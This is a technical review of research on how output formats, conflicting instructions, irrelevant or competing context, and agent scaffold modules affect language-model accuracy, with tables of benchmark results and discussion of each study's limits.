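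A score above 1 means rule tokens were overrepresented among the most heavily weighted tokens. Across seven models on mathematics problems, failed answers had higher scores than successful ones, and the gap widened towards the end of the response.

This is a correlation, so the extra attention to the rules may not cause the failure. A model that has already gone wrong might attend more to the rules, or harder problems might cause both the extra attention and the failure. A stronger test would reduce the attention to the rules during a run and check whether the model recovers its correct answers.

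### Does a required format reduce reasoning accuracy?

Developers often ask for answers in JSON, a format with labelled fields that programs can read easily. Tam, Wu and colleagues reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) that such restrictions significantly reduced reasoning performance. Kurt disputed this in *Say What You Mean*, written on behalf of .txt, a company that works on structured generation. He found that structure improved results on the same datasets and argued that the original study's prompts weren't comparable.

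*Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used matched prompts and found that output format had almost no effect on GPT-4o. The paper's headline figure is no causal effect in 43 of 48 scenarios, but this counts 24 comparisons twice, at two thresholds of statistical significance. At the usual threshold of 0.05, format hurt performance in one of the 24 comparisons and helped in another. On GSM8K, GPT-4o scored 95.4% in plain text and 95.1% in JSON.

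Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, compared easy and hard mathematics, using 100 problems of each kind:

| Model | GSM8K: free text → JSON | Hard competition problems: free text → JSON |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% → 95% | 89.3% → 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96% → 96% | 88.7% → 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 90% → 92% | 56.2% → 44.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95% → 91% | 62.3% → 34.3% |

None of the GSM8K changes is statistically significant, although 100 problems are too few to rule out a loss of several points. On the hard problems, three of the four models became much less accurate. Fan attributes this to formatting competing with reasoning for a limited capacity, which would only hurt models near their limits. But Sonnet and Haiku were almost equally accurate in free text, and only Haiku's accuracy fell sharply with the format. A model's accuracy without the format therefore doesn't show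 how much spare capacity it has.

Much of Haiku's loss came from running out of tokens, because the JSON version asked for several extra fields. GPT-4o mini still lost 28 points with four times the token limit. Letting the models reason in free text and then convert the result to JSON recovered about 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o mini's.

Other tests give conflicting evidence on whether the harm comes from requesting a format or enforcing it. To enforce a format, software blocks every token that would violate it. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) found that requesting a format lowered six open models' scores on difficult reasoning tasks by an average of 3.9 points, and enforcing it lowered them by another 1.6. Three newer closed models, including Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 nano, lost little or nothing from the request. But GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points on competition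 mathematics when the software enforced XML, a different structured format.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes most of the harm to enforcing JSON output rather than requesting it. In its tests of three open models, requesting JSON changed accuracy by −5.7 to +3.4 points. Enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. The size and source of the loss evidently depend on the model and the software, so a developer would need to test requesting and enforcing JSON separately.

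### Ten words or every step

Suppose a user asks "What is 17 × 6 − 4?" and the prompt contains two rules: "Explain every step" and "Answer in at most ten words." The correct answer is 98. Possible replies include:

| Reply | "Explain every step" | "At most ten words" |
|---|---|---|
| 98. | Broken | Followed |
| First multiply 17 by 6, which gives 102. Then subtract 4, which leaves 98. | Followed | Broken (14 words) |
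| Multiply 17 by 6, then subtract 4, and you get 98. | Broken (omits 102) | Broken (11 words) |
| 17×6=102; 102−4=98. | Followed, if equations count as explanation | Followed, if spaces separate words |
| These rules conflict. Which should I follow? | Broken (no answer) | Followed |

A grader that looks only for "98" would accept the first four replies, but one that checks both rules would reject every reply except possibly the fourth. The third reply, an attempt at compromise, breaks both rules, whereas each of the first two follows one.

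If conflicting rules come from different people, the model can rank the rules by who wrote them. Developers train models to put the system prompt above the user's message so that a customer can't override a company's rules. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compared stating this ranking in a system message with training the model on examples of it. Training made the model much more robust, and combining the two methods sometimes worked best.

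Mu and colleagues built such training examples from real system prompts. They used a model to extract the checkable rules and write user messages that either fit the rules or conflicted with them. One system prompt makes the assistant a duck that communicates only through quacks and actions, and a conflicting message commands it to speak English. Training then favours replies in which the duck keeps quacking. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) describes another method, which uses reinforcement learning on conflicts whose correct resolution a program can check. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to rank system messages first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's.

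With such a ranking, the right reply depends on where each rule appears. If the ten-word limit is in the system prompt and the user asks for every step, the model should answer "98." If the positions are reversed, it should give every step. The ranking doesn't help if both rules are in the same system prompt, which can easily happen when a harness assembles the prompt from several modules.

Training doesn't guarantee that a model will follow the ranking. *Control Illusion* (2025) tested six models on 100 ordinary tasks with six pairs of formatting rules that are easy to follow individually but contradict each other. In a simplified example from *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), the user asks for a blog post about a trip to Japan in fewer than 5 sentences, while the system prompt requires at least 10. In another pair, one rule requires a response entirely in English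 and the other requires it entirely in French.

The experiment tested every pair in both directions, for 1,200 prompts in all. Testing both directions matters because a model that always writes in English would obey the system prompt half the time without giving it priority. Placing a rule in the system prompt did not reliably give it priority, even in these simple conflicts. The experiment measured which rule the models followed, so it doesn't show whether such conflicts also make answers to easy questions wrong.

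Newer models also differ in how they handle contradictions. The company Deccan AI reports that GPT-5.2 scored about 70% whether its instructions were clear, in tension or contradictory, and that it tended to point out conflicts and suggest how to resolve them. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 78.6% on instructions in tension to 44.8% on contradictory ones. Gemini more often tried to follow both instructions without mentioning the conflict, and fully followed neither, like the third reply in the table.

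Tools add another source of conflict because the text they return can contain instructions. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) tested 37 model variants. According to *Position, Role or Label?*, it found that how well a model prioritised the system prompt over the user did not predict how well it resisted conflicting instructions in tool results.

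## Is it the length of the added text or its content that does the damage?

Content usually does more damage than length when a model has to find a fact in its context. Thousands of tokens of unrelated text often reduce accuracy only slightly, while a few statements that compete with the right answer can remove most of it. But small models lose accuracy even when the added text is blank, and researchers disagree about why.

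The early experiments did not settle whether length or content caused the loss of accuracy, because adding ordinary text to a prompt changes both. Shi and colleagues (2023) found that a single irrelevant sentence could make models fail arithmetic problems, and Levy and colleagues (2024) found that models reasoned less well when problems were padded to a few thousand tokens. In 2025, the company Chroma reported that 18 leading models became less reliable as their inputs grew, an effect it called "context rot".

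### Padding with essays, spaces and hidden text

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to isolate the effect of length. They split each problem into evidence and a question, put the evidence first and the question last, and inserted up to 30,000 tokens between them. In separate runs, they asked the model to recite the evidence and the question word for word. They reasoned that if the model could recite both but still failed the problem, the cause was not a failure to find the information.

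The easiest task listed the values of 50 variables and asked for the sum of three. Llama 3.1 8B got 96% of these sums right without padding. With 30,000 tokens of Paul Graham's essays between the list and the question, it got 11% right, though it could still recite the text perfectly 83% of the time. Mistral 7B fell from 68% to 2%, while its recitation score fell only from 100% to 99%.

Du and colleagues then replaced the essays with spaces, which should distract a model less. Finally, they masked the padding. A masked token is invisible to the model but still takes up a position, so the question comes 30,000 places after the evidence with nothing readable in between. These are the changes for Llama at 30,000 tokens, in points:

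| Task | Accuracy without padding | Essays | Spaces | Spaces before the evidence | Masked padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of three variables | 96–97% | −85.0 | −48.0 | −20.0 | −50.0 |
| GSM8K | 86–88% | −12.3 | −7.0 | −7.1 | −19.6 |
| MMLU | 63% | −24.2 | −20.2 | −19.4 | −21.1 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 57% | −47.6 | −31.7 | −18.3 | −50.0 |

In one example, the problem sets x1 to 100, x2 equal to x1, and x3 to x2 + 46. After 25,000 spaces, the model correctly worked out that x2 was 100, then replied that it couldn't find x3 because it didn't have the value of x2.

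The paper's results show that content matters as well as length, although it concludes that length alone hurts performance. At 7,500 tokens, essays lowered Llama's score on the sums by 59 points, while spaces lowered it by only 8. The recitation test also has a weakness, because a model that can copy the evidence when asked may still pick out the wrong values while solving the problem.

Larger commercial models did much better, although the researchers tested them only with spaces. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 got every sum right at every length. On GSM8K, GPT-4o lost 7 points at 30,000 tokens, while Gemini gained about 6. A Claude model's reported MMLU score fell 68 points to 15%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model probably stopped answering in the format required for grading. The published table also gives Claude identical figures on two tasks, which suggests a copying error.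 Du and colleagues ran each experiment once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

### Neutral text and rival statements

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, argues that long contexts cause retrieval failures mainly because other statements compete with the evidence. The test hides one fact in a long text, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and ends by asking for the code. Liu kept the length and the position of the fact the same and changed only the surrounding text. These are the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small open model:

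| Surrounding text | Length in tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence | 32,000 | 96–99% |
| The same text, masked | 32,000 | 48–54% |
| Statements in the same form as the fact | 8,000–32,000 | 11–21% |

Most of the damage in the last row came from statements that gave the river a different code. Liu drew the subjects of the competing statements at random from 51 nouns, so a 32,000-token text contained about 50 other codes for the river on average. Some texts of up to 2,048 tokens contained none. The five models Liu tested scored 97% to 100% on those texts, even though the other statements had the same form as the fact. The models scored 25% to 52% when there was at least one other code for the river.

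These low scores partly reflect an unfair question. If a text gives the river several codes and nothing marks one as correct, even a perfect reader has to guess. The experiment is therefore good evidence that contradictions hurt performance, but weaker evidence about text that merely resembles the answer. Liu could not measure the effect of resemblance alone in texts of 4,096 tokens or more, because they all contained a rival code.

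The masking result casts doubt on Du and colleagues' strongest evidence. Masking the random numbers lowered Qwen's score by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, while leaving them visible did not lower it. Liu attributes this to the long gaps in position that masking creates, which do not occur in training. A loss under masking is therefore not a reliable measure of how much length hurts performance.

Reasoning may be different from retrieval. Liu reproduced the masking losses on MMLU with two other models, which lost 11 to 18 points at 30,000 tokens. With 4,096 tokens of added text, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 53.9% on MMLU when the text was masked, 57.5% when it was visible and neutral, and 36.0% when it was spaces, compared with 59.1% with no filler. Spaces were evidently far from neutral for this model, perhaps because thousands of them in a row are unusual text, but Liu didn't test this. The study also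 didn't test visible neutral text on MMLU beyond 4,096 tokens, so it doesn't rule out that length alone harms reasoning at 30,000.

### How four rivals can outweigh a thousand fillers

Liu's explanation rests on how attention works. A model gives each token in the context a score for how relevant it seems at that moment, then converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. The conversion is called softmax. The share that goes to the evidence is

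a* = e^(s*) / (e^(s*) + Σ e^(s_j))

where s* is the score of the evidence and the s_j are the scores of all the other tokens. Because the scores are exponents, a small difference in score makes a large difference in share.

If the evidence scores 10, it adds e^10, or about 22,026, to the denominator. Each filler token with a score of 0 adds only 1, but a rival token with a score of 9.5 adds about 13,360.

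| Other tokens | Calculation | Share left for the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 fillers at 0 | 22,026 / (22,026 + 1,000) | 96% |
| 4 rivals at 9.5 | 22,026 / (22,026 + 53,439) | 29% |

It would take more than 53,000 of these fillers to do as much damage as the four rivals. Length still matters under the formula, however. The evidence would keep only 41% with 32,000 fillers scoring 0, and 52% with 1,000 fillers scoring 3.

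Liu measured this share in eight of each model's attention heads, the components that compute attention. Over 126,473 trials, the logarithm of 1/a* explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much probability the correct answer lost, depending on the model, while the logarithm of the length explained 2% to 8%. This is a correlation, since Liu did not change the attention to see whether the answers changed.

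The formula also predicts that the first few misleading passages do the most harm. *The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) gives an example in which the evidence scores 9, misleading passages score 8 and unrelated ones score 1. Among 100 unrelated passages, the evidence gets 97% of the attention. If ten of them become misleading, its share drops to 21%. Making the other 90 misleading as well causes a smaller drop, to 3%.

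The accuracy of open models, including one with 80 billion parameters, followed a similar pattern on questions with up to 128,000 tokens of context. The misleading passages were Wikipedia text on the right topic that did not contain the answer. For Qwen2.5-7B on one set of questions, 58% of the total loss in accuracy came from the first tenth of these passages. Since the researchers chose the passages for their topic, this suggests that text can do harm without directly contradicting the evidence.

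But length mattered in these experiments too. In one test, Gao and colleagues started with 131,000 tokens, a fifth of them misleading, and removed only random passages. In another, they started with four-fifths misleading text and removed only misleading passages. As the text shrank to 47,000 tokens, accuracy rose by about the same amount in both tests. Removing misleading passages helped more only once almost none were left. The random Wikipedia passages clearly lowered the accuracy of the 7B and 8B models in this test, but Liu's random numbers may be easier to ignore.

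Even at about 1,500 tokens, competition from other passages accounts for part of the loss. *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) gave two small models 20 passages, one of which contained the answer. Phi-2's exact-match score was 52.5% with only the right passage and 24.5% with 19 strong competitors added. Replacing 15 of the strong competitors with weaker ones of the same length raised the score to 30.5%. The small recovery fits Gao and colleagues' finding, since four strong competitors remained, but some of the remaining loss could come from length.

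### Larger and newer models

Strong models seem to cope well with unrelated text, at least when they only have to look something up. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, hid one record among 300, about 20,000 tokens in total. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 found the right answer every time when the other records were unrelated. When those records had the same format but described different people or things, Claude's accuracy fell to 88.9% and GPT-4.1's to 96.7%, though only Claude's drop was statistically significant. When the records had similar names instead, Claude got everything right and GPT-4.1 scored 98.3%, so a shared format seems to have caused more errors than similar names.

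The same paper gives a theoretical reason why the number of competitors should also matter. The more there are, the higher the best-scoring one is likely to be. If the scores vary randomly along a bell curve, the evidence needs a lead that grows roughly as √(log N) to stay ahead of N competitors. This growth is slow, but a model with a fixed lead would eventually fail as N increases.

Arjmandi (2026), in *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, tested newer models by removing irrelevant text. The test, BABILong, scatters simple facts about people and objects through passages from old books. Arjmandi cut each prompt to a quarter of its length while keeping every fact:

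| Model | Full text | Quarter of the text, all facts kept | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.6% | 27.9% | +8.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% | 42.9% | +10.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.5% | 73.3% | +0.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.3% | 95.0% | +1.7 |

Only the gains for Haiku and Sonnet are statistically significant. Both models' scores are suspiciously low for such easy questions. The grader accepted only an exact match on the first line, so part of the gain from shorter prompts may come from the models answering in the right format. GPT-5.5 did well on the task, and the full text lowered its score only slightly, if at all.

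Irrelevant text can still hurt large models on harder tasks. In Lee, Jo and colleagues' *Lost in the Noise* (2026), random documents lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on doctoral-level science questions from 84.4% to 72.0%. On a set of questions that require combining several facts, random documents lowered the model's score only from 87.3% to 85.0%, while misleading text written for each question lowered it to 37.4%.

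Content also mattered more than length for models that read images. *Back to the Question* (2026) found that five irrelevant images lowered accuracy by an average of 13.3 points across three models, compared with 3.2 points for a control of the same length. Removing the irrelevant images after a model had picked the right one fully restored its accuracy, so they had still been interfering after the model made its choice.

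### When the answer isn't in the context

Most of these experiments ask a model to find something in the text. A question about the capital of Australia is different because the model answers from memory. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, come closer to that case. They placed a sentence before "The capital of Germany is" and measured how it changed the model's score for "Berlin" as the next word:

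| Sentence placed before the question | Change in the score for "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Calculator. | −0.2 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

The longer sentence about computers lowered the score almost as much as the false statement about Munich. A lower score doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong answer, because "Berlin" may still score far higher than every other word. Text about something else can also help. The sentence about Paris raised the score, presumably because it showed the model what kind of answer to give.

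The researchers traced part of the harm to a small set of attention heads. When the irrelevant sentence was present, these heads shifted some attention from the question to that sentence and passed on less of the information that supported "Berlin". This fits the softmax formula, in which giving more attention to one token leaves less for the others.

To test the explanation, Kukreja and colleagues stopped about ten heads per model from attending to the added context when producing the answer. On four benchmarks, including versions of GSM8K with irrelevant material, this recovered an average of 57% of the accuracy lost to distractors. This is stronger evidence than Liu's correlation because the researchers directly changed what the heads attended to. The models were open, had at most 8 billion parameters and had not been trained to follow instructions, so commercial assistants may behave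 differently.

### Reciting the evidence first

If surplus text lowers performance, a model might do better by copying out what it needs and working only from that. Du and colleagues tested this by having the model recite the relevant evidence, then giving it a new prompt that contained only the recited text and the question.

On GSM8K problems padded with 26,250 tokens of essays, reciting raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. Accuracy also rose without padding, from 70.6% to 76.2%, so not all of the gain came from shortening the text. GPT-4o gained 2 to 4 points on one set of document questions and 0 to 2.6 on an easier set. Reciting removes both surplus tokens and rival statements, so we can't tell from these gains which of them caused the loss.

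The method takes an extra model call and fails if the model copies the wrong passage. Cutting text without checking what it contains is worse. When Arjmandi kept only the beginning and end of each BABILong prompt, a quarter of the text, GPT-5.5's score fell by 61 points because the cut had removed at least one fact from 99% of the prompts. The question about Australia has no passage to recite, so the equivalent remedy is to send it without the scaffold.

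### What this predicts for prompts and tool schemas

None of these experiments compared a system prompt or a tool schema with neutral text of the same length, so applying their results to scaffolds is an inference. If competition is the main cause, a long prompt about unrelated matters should only slightly reduce a strong model's accuracy on a simple question, although the extra tokens still cost money. That would fit the fact that Anthropic cut most of Claude Code's system prompt with no loss on its coding evaluations.

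A short passage that suggests a competing answer should do more harm than a long passage that is irrelevant. Suppose the travel agency's prompt lists both an old baggage allowance of 20 kg and the new one of 23 kg. Deleting the old figure should help a customer who asks about baggage more than deleting 10,000 tokens of hotel descriptions. Likewise, a model asked for Australia's capital should be more likely to answer wrongly after reading a search result that keeps calling Sydney the country's main city than after reading a much longer page about hotels in Peru.

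The position of scaffold text may also limit its harm. System prompts and schemas usually come before the user's message, so a self-contained question stays intact at the end. In the condition closest to this arrangement, Du and colleagues put the spaces before the evidence. This reduced Llama's loss on the sums from 48 points to 20, but made almost no difference on MMLU.

If the competition account is right, near-duplicate tools in a tool list should do more harm than unrelated ones. The experiments by Choi and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues did not clearly support this prediction.

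Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did very badly on easy questions when it had a tool it didn't need, probably because the content of the tool's schema made the model's job seem narrower than it was. Length and competition between facts don't easily explain the result, since a single tool description is short and contains no rival answer.

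## Do planning, memory and reflection modules interfere with one another?

Combining planning, memory and reflection modules can lower a small model's score, but there is little good evidence that the modules interfere with one another. In the most thorough experiment, more than half of the loss seems to come from each module lowering the score on its own. The loss shrank in larger models, and such modules often help on long tasks. Some of the largest losses came instead from the code connecting a scaffold's parts, which can fail to pass on something the model needs.

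### What each module adds

A builder can implement a module as text in the system prompt or as code that runs between model calls.

| Module | As prompt text | As code |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Questions to answer before each action, such as what information is still missing | A separate call that splits the task into sub-goals |
| Memory | An instruction to keep track of confirmed facts and past searches | A store outside the context, from which a program retrieves notes for the next prompt |
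| Structured reasoning | Headings to fill in at each step, such as "Evidence" and "Next Step" | A search that has the model propose and compare several plans |
| Reflection | Questions to answer after each result, such as whether it is time to submit | A call that criticises a proposed action before the program carries it out |

The text versions come from *More Is Not Always Better* (Ming Liu, 2026). *AgentSpec* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses code versions and runs them in a fixed loop that reads the situation, retrieves memories, reasons, reflects and then acts.

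### All 32 combinations

Liu tested the four text modules and a tool component, each switched on or off, for 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 combinations. The main model, Llama 3.1 8B, had up to four steps to answer each of 100 HotpotQA and 100 GSM8K questions. Liu scored the HotpotQA answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. Liu ran the HotpotQA test with ten random seeds for 16 of the combinations.

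| Components | HotpotQA, F1 (mean of ten runs) | GSM8K, accuracy (one run) |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 0.233 | 22% |
| Tool, reflection | 0.193 | 33% |
| Tool, memory, reflection | 0.193 | 38% |
| Tool, reasoning, reflection | 0.220 | 43% |
| All five | 0.177 | 24% |

On HotpotQA, the full set scored 0.056 below the tool alone (p = 0.023). Liu calls this a 32% degradation, but that figure is the drop divided by the full set's score. Relative to the tool alone, the drop is 24%. On GSM8K, the full set scored slightly higher than the tool alone but 19 points lower than the best set of three.

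Liu also reports that in every setting some smaller set matched or beat the full one. With so many smaller sets to choose from, this would probably happen by chance even if the modules had no effect. The HotpotQA result is more reliable because the difference remains barely significant (p = 0.046) without the first run, which Liu used to pick out the tool alone. In the most informative GSM8K comparison, the full set scored 24% and the same set without planning scored 42%, but even this comes from one run of 100 problems.

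### Sharing out the credit

Liu summarised each component's effect across all 32 combinations by calculating its Shapley value, which game theory uses to divide a joint result among its contributors. A component's Shapley value is the average change in score from adding it, taken over every possible order of adding the components one at a time.

Planning and the tool can be added in only two orders. In the first HotpotQA run, the model scored 0.047 with neither, 0.010 with only planning, 0.284 with only the tool and 0.204 with both.

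| Order | Change when planning enters | Change when the tool enters |
|---|---|---|
| Planning first | 0.010 − 0.047 = −0.037 | 0.204 − 0.010 = +0.194 |
| Tool first | 0.204 − 0.284 = −0.080 | 0.284 − 0.047 = +0.237 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −0.0585 | +0.2155 |

The two values add up to 0.157, which is exactly the difference between having both components and having neither. With five components there are 120 orders, and the results were:

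| Component | HotpotQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | +0.177 | +0.194 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.028 | +0.023 |
| Reflection | +0.004 | +0.065 |
| Memory | −0.016 | +0.015 |
| Planning | −0.029 | −0.057 |

Planning has a negative average contribution on both benchmarks. The 95% confidence interval for HotpotQA, −0.055 to −0.003, only just excludes zero, but the ten-run results support the finding. In all three pairs of combinations that differ only in planning, adding it lowered the score, by 0.011, 0.034 and 0.050.

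### A cost per module or a clash between modules?

Liu defines "cross-component interference" as any case in which adding a component lowers the score. This includes a useless module that lowers the score slightly wherever it appears. In the ordinary sense, modules interfere only if the effect of one depends on which others are present.

Liu's comparison of two formulas helps to tell these apart. The additive formula gives each component a fixed effect:

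score = *c* + Σ *w<sub>i</sub>s<sub>i</sub>*

*s<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if component *i* is present and 0 otherwise. The second formula adds a term for each of the ten possible pairs. When Liu predicted each combination's HotpotQA score from the other 31, the additive formula explained 87% of the variation and the pairwise one only 75%, because the pair terms mostly fitted noise.

In the additive formula fitted to the published scores, planning lowers the score by 0.033 and memory by 0.019, while reasoning raises it by 0.012 and reflection by 0.006. Added together, these effects would put the full set 0.034 below the tool alone, which is about three-fifths of the drop measured over ten runs.

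However, the additive formula fits so well largely because of the tool, whose presence alone explains 86% of the variation. The fixed effects of the other four components explain about two-fifths of the remaining variation, and the rest could be due to either real interference between components or chance.

Liu reports that some modules change from harmful to helpful depending on which others are present. Structured reasoning lowered the score by 0.067 when added to the tool alone but raised it by 0.094 when planning and reflection were also present. However, none of the 20 largest reversals is statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The most striking combination was adding reasoning and reflection together to the tool. In the first run, it scored 0.126 higher than their separate effects predicted, but over ten runs the difference fell to 0.045.

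### What the shared harness cost

The best combination solved 43% of the GSM8K problems, while Llama 3.1 8B solved 86% to 88% when Du and colleagues tested it without padding. The comparison is rough because the prompts and samples differed, but something common to all 32 versions probably lowered accuracy more than any of the modules did.

Without any components, the model did even worse and must have scored about zero. Shapley values add up to the full set's score minus the bare model's score, and the five GSM8K values add up to 0.240, the full set's score. The model probably scored so low because the command for submitting an answer was, as Liu acknowledges, part of the tool component. Much of the tool's large Shapley value may therefore measure only whether the model could submit an answer.

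The same problem weakens Liu's test of whether length caused the losses. Prompts with real components scored 0.18 to 0.20, while prompts with meaningless padding of the same length scored 0.02 to 0.03. Liu concludes that content matters rather than length. But the padded prompts scored about as badly as the combinations without the tool, so they apparently lacked the answer command too. A fair test would add the padding to a prompt that includes the tool.

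A limit of 256 new tokens per step may explain part of the drop in performance from the modules. With all the modules on, the HotpotQA prompt lists 15 points for the model to cover at each step: three for planning and four each for memory, reasoning and reflection. That leaves about 17 tokens per point, before counting the action. A response cut off too early would waste one of the four steps. Each module would also use up its own share of the limit, so each would lower performance by a roughly fixed amount. Xu and colleagues found that most of the damage from a list of 128 tools disappeared once they raised a similar limit. Liu did not test a higher limit.

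### Larger models and longer tasks

The losses shrank as models became more capable. With Llama 3.1 70B, the tool alone scored 0.369 on HotpotQA, the full set 0.372 and the best set 0.441, so most additions helped. With Claude Haiku 4.5, all eight combinations tested scored between 0.395 and 0.398, so the extra modules seem only to have increased token use. Each result comes from a single run of 100 questions.

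Four steps also give planning and memory little chance to be useful. *Think Once, Act Fast* (2026) reports that removing any one of three modules from agents that play text and navigation games lowered success in all six settings. In a household game, removing the memory of past exploration lowered success by 15.7 points on familiar tasks and 17.9 on unfamiliar ones. The modules helped slightly even in a crafting game where the agent already succeeded nearly every time.

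Other ablations are less favourable. In *When Robots Do the Chores* (2026), removing memory slightly raised a household robot's success rate but made it wander much more. Removing the critic, a form of reflection, lowered success by 8.5 points. The best system in *AEL* (2026) used only memory and reflection with a fixed planner. Every added mechanism, including one that revised the planner, lowered its score.

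*SHarP* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) removed modules from existing harnesses, starting with those that seemed to contribute least, using Qwen3.5-122B. OpenHands, a general-purpose agent with 27 removable modules, succeeded on 29.4% of a set of research tasks with all of them, 35.0% with only three and 14.4% with none. The three-module version was the best of several tried on the same tasks, so some of the gain may be luck, but most of the modules evidently contributed little. PaperQA2, an agent that answers questions from scientific papers, did best with its full harness.

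The clearest evidence that modules affect one another comes from Chen and colleagues, who found that the benefit of a richer memory depended on the agent's reasoning method. They had GPT-5 mini run a simulated delivery business and compared a memory that returned mostly raw observations with one that also kept summaries and general lessons. The richer memory raised hourly profit from 8.54 to 30.67 for an agent that alternated reasoning with action, and from 6.18 to 26.78 for one that planned first. An agent that simply reasoned step by step gained less.

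Chen and colleagues also found that a model may not benefit from a scaffold it hasn't trained with. After ordinary reinforcement learning on the delivery task, Qwen3-4B earned 5.80 with a basic set-up but 4.03 to 5.02 with three richer ones. When training included regular summaries of past actions, the same richer set-ups raised its earnings from 5.48 to between 6.57 and 8.27.

### What the reviewer looks for

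Reflection usually helped Chen and colleagues' agents, especially the weaker ones, but a reviewing step can also make a model change a correct answer. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested this on six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. One benchmark, BBQ, tests whether models rely on social stereotypes when answering questions about short passages. Some passages state the answer, and for others the correct reply is that the passage doesn't give enough information.

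Gringras ran the questions through three chains of four calls each, which differed only in their reviewing instructions. The mildest chain changed each model's accuracy by less than 4 points. The chain with the most aggressive instructions to search for bias lowered accuracy for all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 and 22.0 for Mistral Large 2. Most of the loss came from questions whose passages stated the answer. On those, models replied that the answer could not be determined 31.6% of the time, up from 9.4% without the chain.

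Five of the six models had scored above 91% without a chain, so the tasks were fairly simple for them. The extra calls did little harm by themselves. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, an equally aggressive search for misconceptions raised every model's score.

### A procedure in the prompt or in code

To make an assistant follow a set procedure, a developer can put the whole procedure in the system prompt or use an orchestration framework, which is code that tracks the conversation and gives the model instructions for only the current step. *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks* (Dennis, Diamond and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and LangGraph, a popular framework.

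The researchers wrote procedures for travel booking, support for the video-call software Zoom, and insurance claims. Each was a flowchart. The first two had 14 steps each, and the insurance one had 55. At each branch, LangGraph made an extra model call to choose the next step. In each condition, the model held 200 conversations per procedure with simulated customers, and another copy of Claude Sonnet graded them. A conversation failed if it scored 3 or less out of 5 for carrying the procedure through to an end.

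| | Failures: prompt | Failures: LangGraph | Model calls: prompt → LangGraph | Tokens: prompt → LangGraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 11.5% | 24.0% | 8.7 → 10.8 | 27,687 → 17,645 |
| Zoom | 0.5% | 9.0% | 6.9 → 9.4 | 21,429 → 12,517 |
| Insurance | 5.0% | 17.0% | 10.0 → 17.3 | 68,132 → 42,876 |

Putting the whole procedure in the prompt gave higher accuracy than adding control code. The Zoom result is the closest to a regression on a simple task, since the model almost never failed when it could see the whole procedure. The longer prompt made each conversation 1.3 to 1.4 times as expensive, but caching should narrow that gap because the procedure is identical in every call.

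Dennis and colleagues had GPT-4.1 regrade the conversations in case Claude had favoured its own freer writing. Eleven of the 15 comparisons significantly favoured the prompt, and none favoured LangGraph. The prompt's advantage in naturalness mostly disappeared, but its advantages in task success, accuracy and consistency remained.

Dennis and colleagues argue that the framework fragments the model's reasoning because it shows the model only one step at a time. Some failures fit this explanation, such as wrong branch choices that sent an insurance claim through the wrong questions. They also say that the travel agent lost track of whether a budget of €2,600 was for the group or for each person, but that confusion began with the simulated customer. In the published excerpt, the customer first calls the budget a total for four people and then insists that it was per person.

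The experiment covers only one framework, in conversations without outside tools. Dennis and colleagues expect that orchestration could still help when a task needs several different models or when the model is weaker.

### Answer options lost in a split

Some performance losses occur because the scaffold doesn't pass a module the information it needs. A common scaffold splits a task into parts, gives each part to a separate model call and merges the results. Suppose the question is "Which of these cities is furthest south: Canberra, Sydney, Perth or Darwin?" A call that receives only "Which Australian city is furthest south?", without the list, may well answer Hobart, which isn't one of the options. The merging call then has to choose among the four cities based on an answer that doesn't match any of them.

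Gringras noticed this fault in pilot runs, in which none of the workers received the answer options and DeepSeek V3.2 got only a third of 57 TruthfulQA questions right. The fault remained in the main study, where half of the sampled prompts to the splitting step contained markers for answer options, but at most 4% of the sampled prompts to workers did. Across the six models, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 83.5% to 64.2%. Asking models to reason at length without splitting the task changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +5.5 points on a mixed sample of questions, so longer reasoning did not cause the drop.

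Gringras then gave the options to every worker and compared the results on 200 TruthfulQA and BBQ questions:

| Model | Right without scaffold | Right with split | Right with split, options restored | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
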